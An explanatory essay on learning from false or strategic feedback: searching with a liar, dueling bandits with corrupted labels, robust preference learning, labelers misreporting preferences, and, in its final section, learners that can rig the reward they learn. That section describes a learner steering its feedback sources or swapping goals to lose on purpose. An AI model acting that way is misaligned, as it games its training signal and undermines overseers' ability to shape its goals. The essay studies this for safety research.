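This takes at most 25 questions. If the answerer never lies, it takes only 22, which is two more than if the questioner had known that every answer would be true. Asking about the leading candidate alone in step 2 would reduce the 22 to 21, but might take 26 questions if there was a lie.

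Checking answers by repeating questions takes many more questions. *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) proves theorems for a questioner who may ask only about single binary digits. The last two columns of the table, for a million numbers, follow from these theorems.

| Lies allowed | Best strategy | Digits only, each question chosen after the last answer | Digits only, all questions chosen in advance |
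|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| 2 | 29 | 62 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 83 | 140 |

The question in step 2 checks all 20 digits at once, while repeating a question checks only one. With the best strategy, each possible lie adds only four or five questions, about as many as it takes to find out which of 25 or 30 answers was false. The number of extra questions grows slowly with the size of the problem. With a trillion numbers, allowing for one lie raises the total from 40 questions to 46.

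If some numbers are more likely than others, the questioner can use fewer questions both to find the number and to deal with false answers. *The Entropy of Lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best strategy needs roughly H + k·H₂ questions. H is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible numbers, where p is a number's probability, and H₂ is the average of log₂ log₂(1/p). A number with a probability of 1 in 16 counts as 4 in the first average and 2 in the second, while a one-in-a-million number counts as about 20 and 4.3.

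The best strategies may require questions that are hard to state, since describing an arbitrary set of numbers can take a million bits. Cicalese and Rossi show that for up to three lies and large enough problems, the questioner can ask only about sets made up of at most four intervals and still need no extra questions.

### When lies are a constant share of the answers

If the answerer may instead lie in a constant share r of the answers, there is a threshold above which no number of questions is enough. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that this threshold depends on the rules of the game:

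| Rule | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| At every point, lies make up at most a share r of the answers so far | 1/2 |
| Lies make up at most a share r of the answers by the end | 1/3 |
| The same, but the answerer sees all the questions before answering | 1/4 |

Below each threshold, the number of questions needed is proportional to log n. The first rule favors the questioner most because it limits early lies. If r is 40%, the first two answers must be true under this rule, whereas the first 40 of 100 answers could all be false under the second.

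The threshold is 1/4 because a yes-or-no question can separate at most about half of all pairs of numbers. If the questioner fixes all the questions in advance, some pair must therefore have the same true answers to about half of them. The answerer can make those two numbers indistinguishable by lying on half of the remaining questions, which is about a quarter of the total.

A strategy by Dhagat and colleagues shows where 1/3 comes from when the questioner can react to answers. The questioner keeps a chain of ever smaller ranges that contain the number, according to the answers kept so far. At each step, the questioner asks whether the number is in the left half of the current range and, if the answer is no, whether it is in the right half. Two noes contradict the earlier answer that the number was in the current range, so at least one of the three answers is false. The questioner then discards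 all three and returns to the previous range. Each lie therefore wastes at most three answers, and the strategy makes progress as long as fewer than a third of the answers are lies.

This takes at most (2·log₂ n + 1)/(1 − 3r) questions, rounded up. For about a million numbers, the maximum is 59 questions if 10% of the answers may be false, 103 at 20%, 410 at 30% and 4,100 at 33%. As with the Kearns-Li threshold, the increase is modest when the share of false answers is small and steep near the limit.

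The kinds of questions allowed also matter. If the questioner can only ask whether the number is below some value, the paper's bound rises from 59 to 327 questions when 10% of the answers can be lies. If it must also choose all these questions in advance, it can distinguish only about 1/(2r) numbers, where r is the fraction of answers that can be lies, or roughly five numbers at 10%. This is because only one such question separates two neighboring numbers, and the answerer can concentrate its lies on that question. A questioner that can react to earlier answers can ask more questions where doubt remains.

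The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/4 apply when the answerer chooses when to lie. Marini and Montagna explain that if each answer is instead false at random, with a fixed probability below one half, the questioner can reach any probability of being right, short of certainty, by repeating each question enough times.

### Learning preferences while acting on them

Preferences differ from secret numbers in two ways. An honest person who prefers A to B may still choose B 40% of the time, so a surprising answer doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Also, a learner often has to act before it is sure, as a recommender system does when it shows people options it is still learning about.

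Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced a model of this situation, called dueling bandits, in 2009. In each of T rounds, the learner shows someone two options and observes which one they prefer. The person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. The learner's regret in a round is the sum, over the two options shown, of the best option's probability of beating that option minus 0.5. If the best option would beat one of them 60% of the time and the other 70%, the regret is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The regret is zero only if the learner compares the best option with itself, and the learner gains no information from that comparison.

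With honest feedback, the best learners have a worst-case regret of order √T over T rounds, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. The worst case occurs when two options are hard to tell apart. If one beats the other with probability 50% plus Δ, the learner needs about 1/Δ² comparisons to find out which is better. Each comparison adds about Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. When Δ is 0.001, the comparisons take up all million rounds and the regret is about 1,000. The regret is lower if Δ is larger, because the learner finds the better option sooner, and also if Δ is smaller, because each mistake adds less.

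### Why false answers add a loss of order C

Now suppose an adversary can falsify up to C answers (the corruption budget) and the learner knows C. After m comparisons of A and B, the false answers can have changed the observed share by at most C/m. A careful learner therefore keeps testing both options until one leads by more than C/m plus the usual allowance for chance. This takes about 1/Δ² + C/Δ comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Each comparison adds about Δ to the regret, so the total regret is about 1/Δ + C. The false answers add regret in proportion to their number, and this added regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

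A learner that makes no allowance for lies can do far worse. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time. A learner that expects honest answers may drop the apparent loser after 100 or 200 comparisons, so a few dozen false answers can make it drop A for good. It then shows B twice in every round and loses 0.2 each time, or 200,000 over a million rounds. The careful learner, which allows for up to C = 500 false answers, makes at least several thousand comparisons and loses on the order of 1,000.

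The careful learner's loss runs into the hundreds even if nobody lies, because it still has to rule out the possibility of 500 lies. The extra loss depends on how many lies it allows for rather than how many occur. Over a million rounds, allowing for up to about 1,000 lies adds no more loss than learning ordinarily involves in the worst case.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

When a learner estimates the weights of many features at once, some false answers do more damage than others. A single answer about a feature it has seldom tested can change its estimate a lot. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Qiwei Di, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu, 2024) addresses this with a learner that knows C and gives less weight to comparisons it is more uncertain about.

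The learner can limit how far one answer shifts its estimate, relative to what it already knows. If this limit is inversely proportional to C, the number of false answers, then those answers together can do only about as much damage as ordinary chance error. But honest answers about unfamiliar features also count for less, so the learner takes longer to rule out poor options, which adds regret proportional to C.

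*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* applies the same idea to learners that care about rare bad outcomes. It judges a policy by its average reward in the worst share p of cases, for example the worst 5%. In each of T episodes, a person compares the learner's behavior with a fixed reference. Up to logarithms and smaller terms, the regret is at most

(d/κ)·√(T/p) + d·C/(κ·p)

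where d is the number of features and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the second is the cost of corruption. Focusing on the worst 5% multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20, because an error that affects exactly those cases counts 20 times as much as it would in an overall average.

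The algorithm sets each weight before it receives the label, using only the features of the compared behavior. Unlike trimming, it therefore doesn't reduce the weight of an honest answer for being surprising. If the supplied C is zero, all weights equal 1 and resistance to manipulation doesn't reduce learning efficiency. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the algorithm consistently had lower regret than a robust learner that weighted all comparisons equally.

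### Errors that fade over time

People may become more accurate as they find out what they like, which might make learning easier. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies a person whose perception of the difference between two options can be off by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1) in round t, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.75 and the constant is 1, the error can be as large as 1 in the first round, 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. The total error, which plays the role of C, is of order T^ρ. It is a sum of shifts in perceived value, and a small shift changes the probability of a choice only slightly.

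Cheng and colleagues prove that any learner, even one that knows ρ, has regret of at least order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger, in the worst case. This matches earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption. They treat the match only as a hint that fading errors are no easier to learn from than arbitrary ones, because the earlier bounds apply to somewhat different problems.

A simple case shows why a fading limit on the adversary's shifts doesn't help. Suppose the options lie on a line from −0.1 to 0.1, and the best one is at one of the two ends. An option's value falls by half the square of its distance from the best one. The learner doesn't know which end is best, and an adversary can make the answers look the same in both cases by shifting the perceived difference by at most 0.02 in each comparison. Whatever two options the learner shows, it loses at least 0.01 per round on average over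 the two possibilities. Over a million rounds, a total shift of at most 20,000 causes an average loss of at least 10,000. The adversary never needs a shift larger than 0.02, so a limit that starts high and falls to 0.02 by the last round doesn't protect the learner.

The theorem also multiplies the bound by d, the number of dimensions. For the part of the bound that comes from corruption, the proof considers only how much corruption the adversary needs to hide one coordinate of the best option at a time. Hiding all d coordinates at once can take d times as much. The argument therefore supports a loss proportional to the total corruption, but not the factor of d.

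Their algorithm, RoSMID, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if it is given ρ. In each round it compares its current option with a nearby one and moves according to the answer. It takes smaller steps when ρ is larger. The guarantee requires strongly concave rewards, meaning they have a single peak and curve downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

### When nobody knows how many answers are false

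Developers seldom know the number of false answers, C. Whether a learner needs to know C depends on when the adversary acts. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a weak adversary, who chooses the corruption before seeing which options the learner shows, from a strong one, who chooses it afterward. Against weak adversaries, other researchers have found algorithms that perform optimally with both honest and corrupted feedback without knowing C. A dishonest labeler is a strong adversary, because labelers see the options before they answer.

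The difference between strong and weak adversaries matters most for options that the learner rarely tries. Suppose the learner tries an unpromising option in only 1,000 of a million rounds, chosen at random. A strong adversary can falsify only those 1,000 answers. A weak adversary doesn't know which rounds to target, so it would have to corrupt nearly all of the million answers to be sure of the same effect.

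A strong adversary can therefore exploit a learner that settles quickly. Suppose option A is worth 0.25, and B is worth either 0.125 or 0.375. If B is worse, the learner loses 0.125 each time it shows B, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 on clean feedback shows B at most 8,000 times. If B is better, an adversary can lower its apparent worth by 0.25 each time it appears, for a total change of at most 2,000. This looks the same to the learner as the first case, so it keeps showing A and loses about 125,000 over a million rounds. An adversary would have to change the feedback more to fool a learner that tested B more often, but that learner would lose more whenever B really was worse.

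Some earlier methods can handle an unknown C, but false answers greatly increase their regret bounds. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) note that two of these methods, designed for learners that choose from a continuous range of options, have regret bounds at least C times as large as they would be with clean feedback. If the bound with clean feedback were 1,000 and C were 100, the bound would rise to at least 100,000, compared with 1,100 if C were only added to it.

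### Trading speed for robustness

Instead of telling the learner C, a developer can choose in advance how cautious it should be. In RoSMID this choice is a number α between 1/2 and 1. It sets the learning rate, which determines the size of the steps, to about T^(−α). Cheng and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most of order

T^α + T^((1−α)/2)·C + C

if one ignores logarithms and the number of dimensions. They also prove that for some strongly concave reward functions, RoSMID's regret is at least of order T^α even when all feedback is honest.

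The first term comes from taking small steps, which make the learner slower to leave a poor starting point. The second measures how much the algorithm magnifies false answers. As RoSMID approaches what seems to be the best option, it compares options that lie closer and closer together. Each answer then gives less information about which direction is better, so the algorithm multiplies the answers by a growing factor to compensate, and this also magnifies the false ones. After a million rounds, the factor is about 32 for α = 1/2 and about 5.6 for α = 3/4.

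The table gives the figures for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions. The third column shows the total corruption at which the regret bound reaches T and so becomes useless.

| α | Worst-case regret on clean feedback | Corruption tolerated | Guaranteed regret if C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 327,000 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 63,000 | 172,000 |
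| 0.75 | 32,000 | 178,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | 501,000 | 281,000 |

Raising α from 1/2 to 3/4 increases the tolerated corruption less than sixfold but multiplies the regret on clean feedback by about 32, from about 1,000 to at least 32,000. Of the four settings, 0.75 has the best guarantee when the total corruption C is 10,000, and 0.5 has the best when there is no corruption. Even the best setting's regret bound at C = 10,000 is far above the roughly 11,000 that RoSMID can guarantee for the same total if the corruption fades at a known rate, so most of the extra regret here comes from not knowing in advance how the corruption will behave.

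Cheng and colleagues find a similar tradeoff for Yue and Joachims's original algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, which also works for concave rewards that aren't strongly concave. Its parameter is also called α, but here smaller values make the algorithm more cautious. The worst-case regret on clean feedback and the tolerated corruption are both of order T^(1−α). At α = 1/4 both are about 32,000, and at α = 0.1 both are about 251,000. With the same clean regret of 32,000, RoSMID tolerates more than five times as much corruption, but only if the rewards are strongly concave.

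The experiments ran both algorithms on simulated people for 100,000 rounds, with five-dimensional options. With α at 0.9, RoSMID's regret still grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T, when the total corruption was of order T^0.95. With α at 0.8 it did not, but when the corruption was only of order √T, regret grew more slowly than with α at 0.9. Sparring, a simpler method that sets two ordinary learners against each other, did about as well as RoSMID in another test with unknown corruption, although it has no theoretical guarantee. Each result is an average of only five runs, and the estimates of how fast regret grows come from the last 1% of the rounds.

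### Why a faster learner is cheaper to mislead

The two tradeoffs hold for these algorithms, and adjusting the learning rate may not be the best way to gain robustness. But Cheng and colleagues also prove a lemma that applies to any algorithm. If a learner's regret on clean feedback is at most R for all strongly concave rewards, then an adversary whose budget the learner doesn't know can cause a loss proportional to T with a total corruption of about √(R·T).

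The proof compares two situations. Suppose a recommender divides its space between news and music. In the first, people value only news, and the best choice is all news. In the second, they value both equally, and the best choice is half of each. If the recommender gives music a share x in the first situation, it loses at least x². In the second situation, an adversary can make music look worthless by lowering its perceived value by x.

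The adversary's total cost is thus the sum of the shares that the learner gives to music, and the learner's regret of at most R limits the sum of their squares. For a given R, the cost is highest when the learner gives music the same share in every round. With R = 1,000 and a million rounds, that share is about 3%, and the adversary can hide the value of music at a cost of at most about 32,000. The learner then continues to show almost only news and loses about 0.25 per round, or 250,000 in total. With R = 32,000, the share is about 18%, and the adversary's cost may be as high as 178,000.

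Small experiments help here because the learner loses little reward by running them, compared with the amount of corruption the adversary needs to hide their results. By contrast, in the earlier example with options A and B, the learner's loss was proportional to how often it tried B, so the adversary needed a corruption budget of only about twice the learner's clean regret. The robustness gained from a given amount of exploration therefore depends on how steeply rewards fall away from the best option.

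The lemma assumes that the learner observes numerical rewards. The same reasoning works for comparisons, because the adversary then needs to cancel only the difference between the two options' shares of music, which is never larger than the sum of those shares.

The lemma's limits of 32,000 and 178,000 equal the corruption RoSMID tolerates at α = 1/2 and α = 3/4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, no other algorithm with the same worst-case regret on clean feedback can withstand more corruption before it fails completely. But the lemma doesn't determine how much a learner has to lose when corruption is below these limits. At C = 10,000, for example, some other algorithm might do much better than the guarantees in the table. Cheng and colleagues call the best possible tradeoff under unknown corruption a fundamental open question.

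## People who misreport their preferences to get their way

A corruption budget assumes that an adversary can falsify only a limited number of answers. If every labeler could gain from a false answer, the learner can't count on an honest majority. But these strategic labelers lie only when it gets them a result they prefer, so a developer can look for a rule that makes honesty everyone's best choice.

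Under a strategyproof method, a labeler can't expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the other labelers report. An approximately strategyproof method limits the expected gain to a small amount. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a lie as a false set of reward weights that the labeler follows in every comparison. Lies of this kind include exaggeration, since a labeler who picks A over B every time seems to care more about the difference between them than one who picks A 73% of the time.

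### How a lie pays off

In an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a learner chooses between option A, with features (1/2, 1/2), and option B, with features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The learner picks the option with the higher total reward.

| | Labeler 1's true reward | Labeler 2's true reward | True total | Labeler 1's reward under the lie | Total the learner sees |
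|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The learner picks A if both labelers are honest, but B if labeler 1 claims weights of (1, −1), as though the second feature were harmful. This lie raises labeler 1's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to zero, and reduces the total by a quarter. The same lie can also succeed against a learner that maximizes the payoff of the worst-off labeler.

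One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers each get a value of 1 from option A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to value that feature slightly more than the other ten together value A, the learner picks B, and the total value people actually get falls from 10 to 0.01. The lie works only if the learner accepts such an extreme report. If the learner capped everyone's weights at the level of the other ten, it would still pick A.

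Labelers can also mislead a learner without exaggerating. Suppose five people each compare three answers in pairs. Three people prefer B to A and A to C, and two prefer A to B and B to C. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by how many comparisons they win, so B comes first with 8 wins to A's 7. If the two who favor A claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 6 wins and A comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that RLHF gives labelers an incentive to misreport, because it implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that can be manipulated in the same way.

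Whether this lie helps the liar depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that picks between two options with the probabilities that the fitted Bradley-Terry model assigns, rather than always choosing the one with the higher reward. If it faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, everyone does as well on average as if a randomly chosen labeler answered each question. Claiming to prefer C to B then makes the model choose C over B more often, which the liar doesn't want. In this setting, people do best by answering honestly if they always answer the same question the same way. If their answers vary, they can gain by exaggerating, because someone who really picks A 73% of the time can get more of A by always picking it.

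### Why honesty can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their limit on strategyproof methods by turning the learning problem into an election:

1. Give every option a feature of its own, so that labelers can rank the options in any order.
2. Translate each ranking into rewards of about 1 for the top two options and about zero for the rest.
3. Any strategyproof learner now defines a strategyproof voting rule, in which the option it chooses is the winner.
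4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness has to be a dictatorship if three or more options can win. One fixed voter's favorite then always wins.
5. The learner therefore either obeys a single labeler or only ever chooses between the same two options.

Suppose there are ten labelers, and the dictator's favorite option is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the others. The second choice is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to each of the other nine. The learner picks the favorite, for a total value of 1, when the second choice would have given 9.99. A learner that can only choose between two options can do even worse, because everyone may want a third.

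The proof for learners that use chance has a gap because it assumes that every such strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two options. But picking a labeler at random and then choosing at random between that person's top two options is also strategyproof, and in the paper's example it would have a one-half chance of finding the option that everyone likes.

A simpler argument shows that the limit still holds. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite, worth 0.001 to them, and values every other option at 0. Whatever the learner does, at least one labeler's favorite has a 10% chance or less of being chosen. Now suppose that favorite is worth 1 to that labeler instead. A strategyproof learner can't raise its chance, because labelers who cared only a little would then pretend to care a lot. The learner therefore achieves a value of at most about 0.1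 on average, when the best option is worth 1.

The loss thus arises because strategyproof methods can't respond to how strongly people feel. If no option has a negative reward, letting a randomly chosen one of the k labelers decide guarantees 1/k of the best achievable welfare, which is the most any strategyproof method can guarantee. The guarantee holds because each labeler gets, on average, at least 1/k of the most they could get.

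These arguments all assume that the learner knows every reported weight exactly, rather than estimating it from samples, so extra comparisons cannot reduce the factor-of-k loss in welfare.

The loss is usually smaller in practice. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the random-labeler rule to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, it lost 26% of the welfare that the best rule gained over tossing a coin. The rule can lose almost all of that gain in the worst case, but only when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose.

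### When people disagree along a single line

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. Suppose five labelers want a chatbot's formality set to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. The median is 5. If the person who wants 7 claims to want 10, the median stays at 5, and if they claim to want 1, it falls to 3, further from what they want. With an average, the first lie would work, because it would raise the result from 5.2 to 5.8. With an even number of people, taking the midpoint of the middle two answers can also reward lying, and Moulin avoided this problem by adding a fictitious voter.

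How much welfare is lost by choosing the median depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. If it grows in proportion, the median is the best choice, so using it loses no welfare. If it grows with the square of the distance, the average is best, and the median at most doubles the total dissatisfaction because it never lies more than one standard deviation from the average. A developer who wants to keep the least satisfied person as close as possible would choose the midpoint between the two extremes. For that goal, *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) proves that a broad class of truthful rules, including randomized ones, can't guarantee less than about twice the best achievable distance. In all three cases, the loss stays within a factor of about two of the minimum, however many people take part.

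A rule that would be best if everyone were honest can do badly when people adjust their reports to it. *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (2015) considers self-interested participants who report sensor readings. It cites an earlier finding that with the optimal linear estimator, honesty is not an equilibrium and the estimate gets worse as more sensors join. If the median is used instead, honesty is an equilibrium.

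### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to reward functions with many features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Fit reward weights to each labeler's comparisons separately, by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each fit, build a confidence set of weights that are also plausible given the data.
3. Take one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and compute the median weight for every feature. Do this for all possible selections.
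4. Choose the policy with the highest value under the least favorable of these medians.

The guarantees assume the learner can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so the achievable combinations form a box (a hyperrectangle). The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the weight is negative, so a lie about one feature can't affect another. In the example with options A and B, the lie worked because the learner could get more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second. Real answers often involve such conflicts. For example, an answer can't be both brief and exhaustive.

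If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, this method would be strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a small incentive to exaggerate remains. The confidence set of a labeler who slightly likes a feature may include negative weights, and the labeler can prevent this by claiming to like the feature a lot. The most a labeler can gain by lying is of order

κ·√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons have poorer coverage. They have to cover every policy the learner might choose, because the other labelers' reports could lead to any of them. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons per labeler, √(d/n) is 0.1.

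When everyone is honest, the method falls short of the best achievable average welfare by at most about

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the paper's proof assumes that the two converge as labelers join. That is true of a symmetric bell curve but not of lopsided preferences. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly dislike emoji, with a weight of −1, and 40% like them a lot, with a weight of 4. The average weight is 1, so using emoji maximizes welfare. The median is −1 however many labelers join, so the learner avoids emoji.

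The second term comes from estimating each labeler's weights separately. Suppose ten labelers agree completely and each makes 10,000 comparisons, again with 100 features. A learner that pooled all 100,000 comparisons would have an error of about 0.03, ignoring constants. The bound for the pessimistic median is 1, and reducing it to 0.03 would take 1,000 times as many comparisons.

This is an upper bound, and the actual loss of efficiency is probably much smaller. The factor of k appears because the proof adds up the errors of all k labelers, whereas a median can't move further than the largest change in any of its inputs. The paper's lower bound for any method, of order √(d/n), has no factor of k. If the errors in the ten estimates were roughly normal, a plain median of them would need at most 57% more data than pooling, which is the median's usual inefficiency. The pessimistic version may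 need more, because a labeler's confidence set doesn't shrink when other labelers join.

Taken at face value, the bound also implies that learning would be very slow. If a developer divides a fixed number of comparisons among labelers, adding labelers lowers the first term and raises the second. With a million comparisons, the bound is lowest at about 18 labelers. Even with the best number of labelers, halving the bound takes 256 times as much data, rather than the usual four times as much.

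### Limiting how hard each person can pull

Taking the median of each feature separately can produce a result that nobody wants. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) give the example of three people dividing a budget among three projects. Each person wants all the money to go to a different project, so the median share for every project is zero and the rule spends nothing.

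The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal, splits the money equally. Each person in effect pulls the result toward their ideal with the same force, however far away that ideal is. As with the ordinary median, a minority can't move the result anywhere it likes, even if its members collude.

People can still gain by lying about the direction in which they want to pull. In an example with three people, the result ends up about 1.15 times as far from one person's ideal if that person is honest as it does if they lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on this ratio holds in every case. But if many people's ideals come independently from the same smooth distribution, the ratio is at most about

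(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

where Λ compares how strongly the other people's pulls resist a small shift in different directions, as the ratio of the strongest resistance to the weakest. If resistance is equal in all directions, Λ is 1 and lying gains nothing. At Λ = 4 the limit is 1.25, and at Λ = 100 it is about 5. Resistance is uneven when opinion is polarized along a few dimensions. The best lie then tends to move a person's report toward those dimensions, which gives everyone else more reason to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could continue until the vote ignores everything except the most polarized issue. Rescaling the dimensions before taking the median could remove the incentive, but they leave open how to find the right scaling.

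Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, limit each person's influence directly, for platforms where people rate only a few of many items. An ordinary median doesn't protect an item with a single rating, because that one person decides its score. Allouah and colleagues require that removing any voter change no item's score by more than a chosen limit L, so F liars can move a score by at most F·L. One rule that satisfies this sets an item's score to the value z that minimizes

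z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θᵢ|

where the θᵢ are the item's ratings. The second term alone would give the median, and the first pulls the score toward zero. If L is 0.1, a single rating of 10 gives a score of 0.1, ten such ratings give a score of 1, and it takes 100 of them to reach 10.

Unlike the k-fold loss of welfare, this is a loss of sample efficiency, and it occurs even when everyone is honest. In the guarantee for the full algorithm, which also corrects for people's different rating scales, halving L doubles the number of voters each item needs. Allouah and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this tradeoff. No algorithm can avoid it entirely, because an item without ratings has some default score and N voters can move it by at most N·L. But their guarantee requires far more voters than this limit does. With L = 0.1, it requires more than 8,000 voters per item if the largest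 difference between items is ten times the smallest. In simulations with 150 voters, the same L reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody was malicious.

A limit on influence ensures that a lie shifts any score by at most 2L compared with an honest answer. But a small shift can change which item comes first, and exaggerating may still help, so the limit doesn't make a method strategyproof.

### Paying for honest answers

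Payments can avoid the k-fold loss because they give people a reason not to overstate how much they care. The standard scheme in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their report causes to others. In the example with options A and B, labeler 1's lie reduces labeler 2's reward by 1/2, so labeler 1 has to pay 1/2. Lying then yields 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, while honesty yields 1/2 and requires no payment. With honest reports, the learner picks A and no welfare is lost.

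*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies groups that each report a reward function to a developer who wants to maximize their combined welfare. It finds that without payments, a group can gain by misreporting in most circumstances. For instance, a group can understate how much it likes an answer that the model would often give anyway.

Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The scheme assumes that people can weigh a chatbot's behavior against money, and that the developer can collect from them. A developer could deduct the charge from a contractor's fee, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has no fee to deduct it from. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly calls contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers infeasible with ordinary, anonymous users.

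Anonymity also lets labelers evade the payment rule. Labeler 1 could open a second account and tell the same lie from both. The learner would then pick B even if one of the two reports were removed, so neither account changes the outcome on its own and neither pays anything.

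## Learners that can influence the feedback they learn from

Strategic labelers misreport because the learner acts on their answers, and the learner can have a similar incentive to influence those answers. If people are still teaching it what to maximize, it can score higher by steering them toward a goal that is easy to reach. Using medians and payments to discourage misreporting doesn't prevent this, because every labeler may be answering sincerely.

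### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10, and medicine is harder, with a reward of 1. Whether the child can manipulate the lesson depends on what the parents would say.

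| What the child knows in advance | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | riggable |

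A learning process is riggable if the learner's choices can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over all possible outcomes, and unriggable if they cannot. In the last row, the child can rig the process because it picks its own goal by picking whom to ask. A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusions depend only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. The parents' shared opinion is such a fact in the first row. The second row has no such fact, because when the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on whom it asks.

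Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it would play white with the goal of black winning, or black with the goal of white winning. Each goal has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

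Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after any course of events. The counterpart leads to the same behavior, but its goal can be strange. For parents who answer independently and would both say banker, it sets the goal to 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would endorse. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore stops the learner from changing its goal but doesn't ensure that the goal is sensible.

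### Giving up reward to steer the lesson

A riggable learner may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal | Reward under the goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
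| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both goals. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 under one goal with 1 under the other.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner that maximizes its expected reward never chooses an option that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. Its average reward function is the same whatever it does, so it gains nothing by steering what it learns. For any riggable process, however, some assignment of rewards makes the learner choose such an option. The proof uses two actions, the first leading to goal X and the second to goal Y. The first action earns 1 under X and −1 under Y, and the second earns 2 under X and 0 under Y. The second always earns 1 more under the same goal, but the learner takes the first because it earns 1 under X, while the second earns 0 under Y. The proof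 shows only that such rewards exist, so a particular riggable learner may never behave this way.

### Learning what people would have said

Suppose a learner's goal is written on a note in an envelope. If somebody wrote the note and sealed the envelope an hour ago, the learner can't influence the goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the learner can choose it by writing the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third instruction, to maximize whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the learner on. The learner can still write a note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

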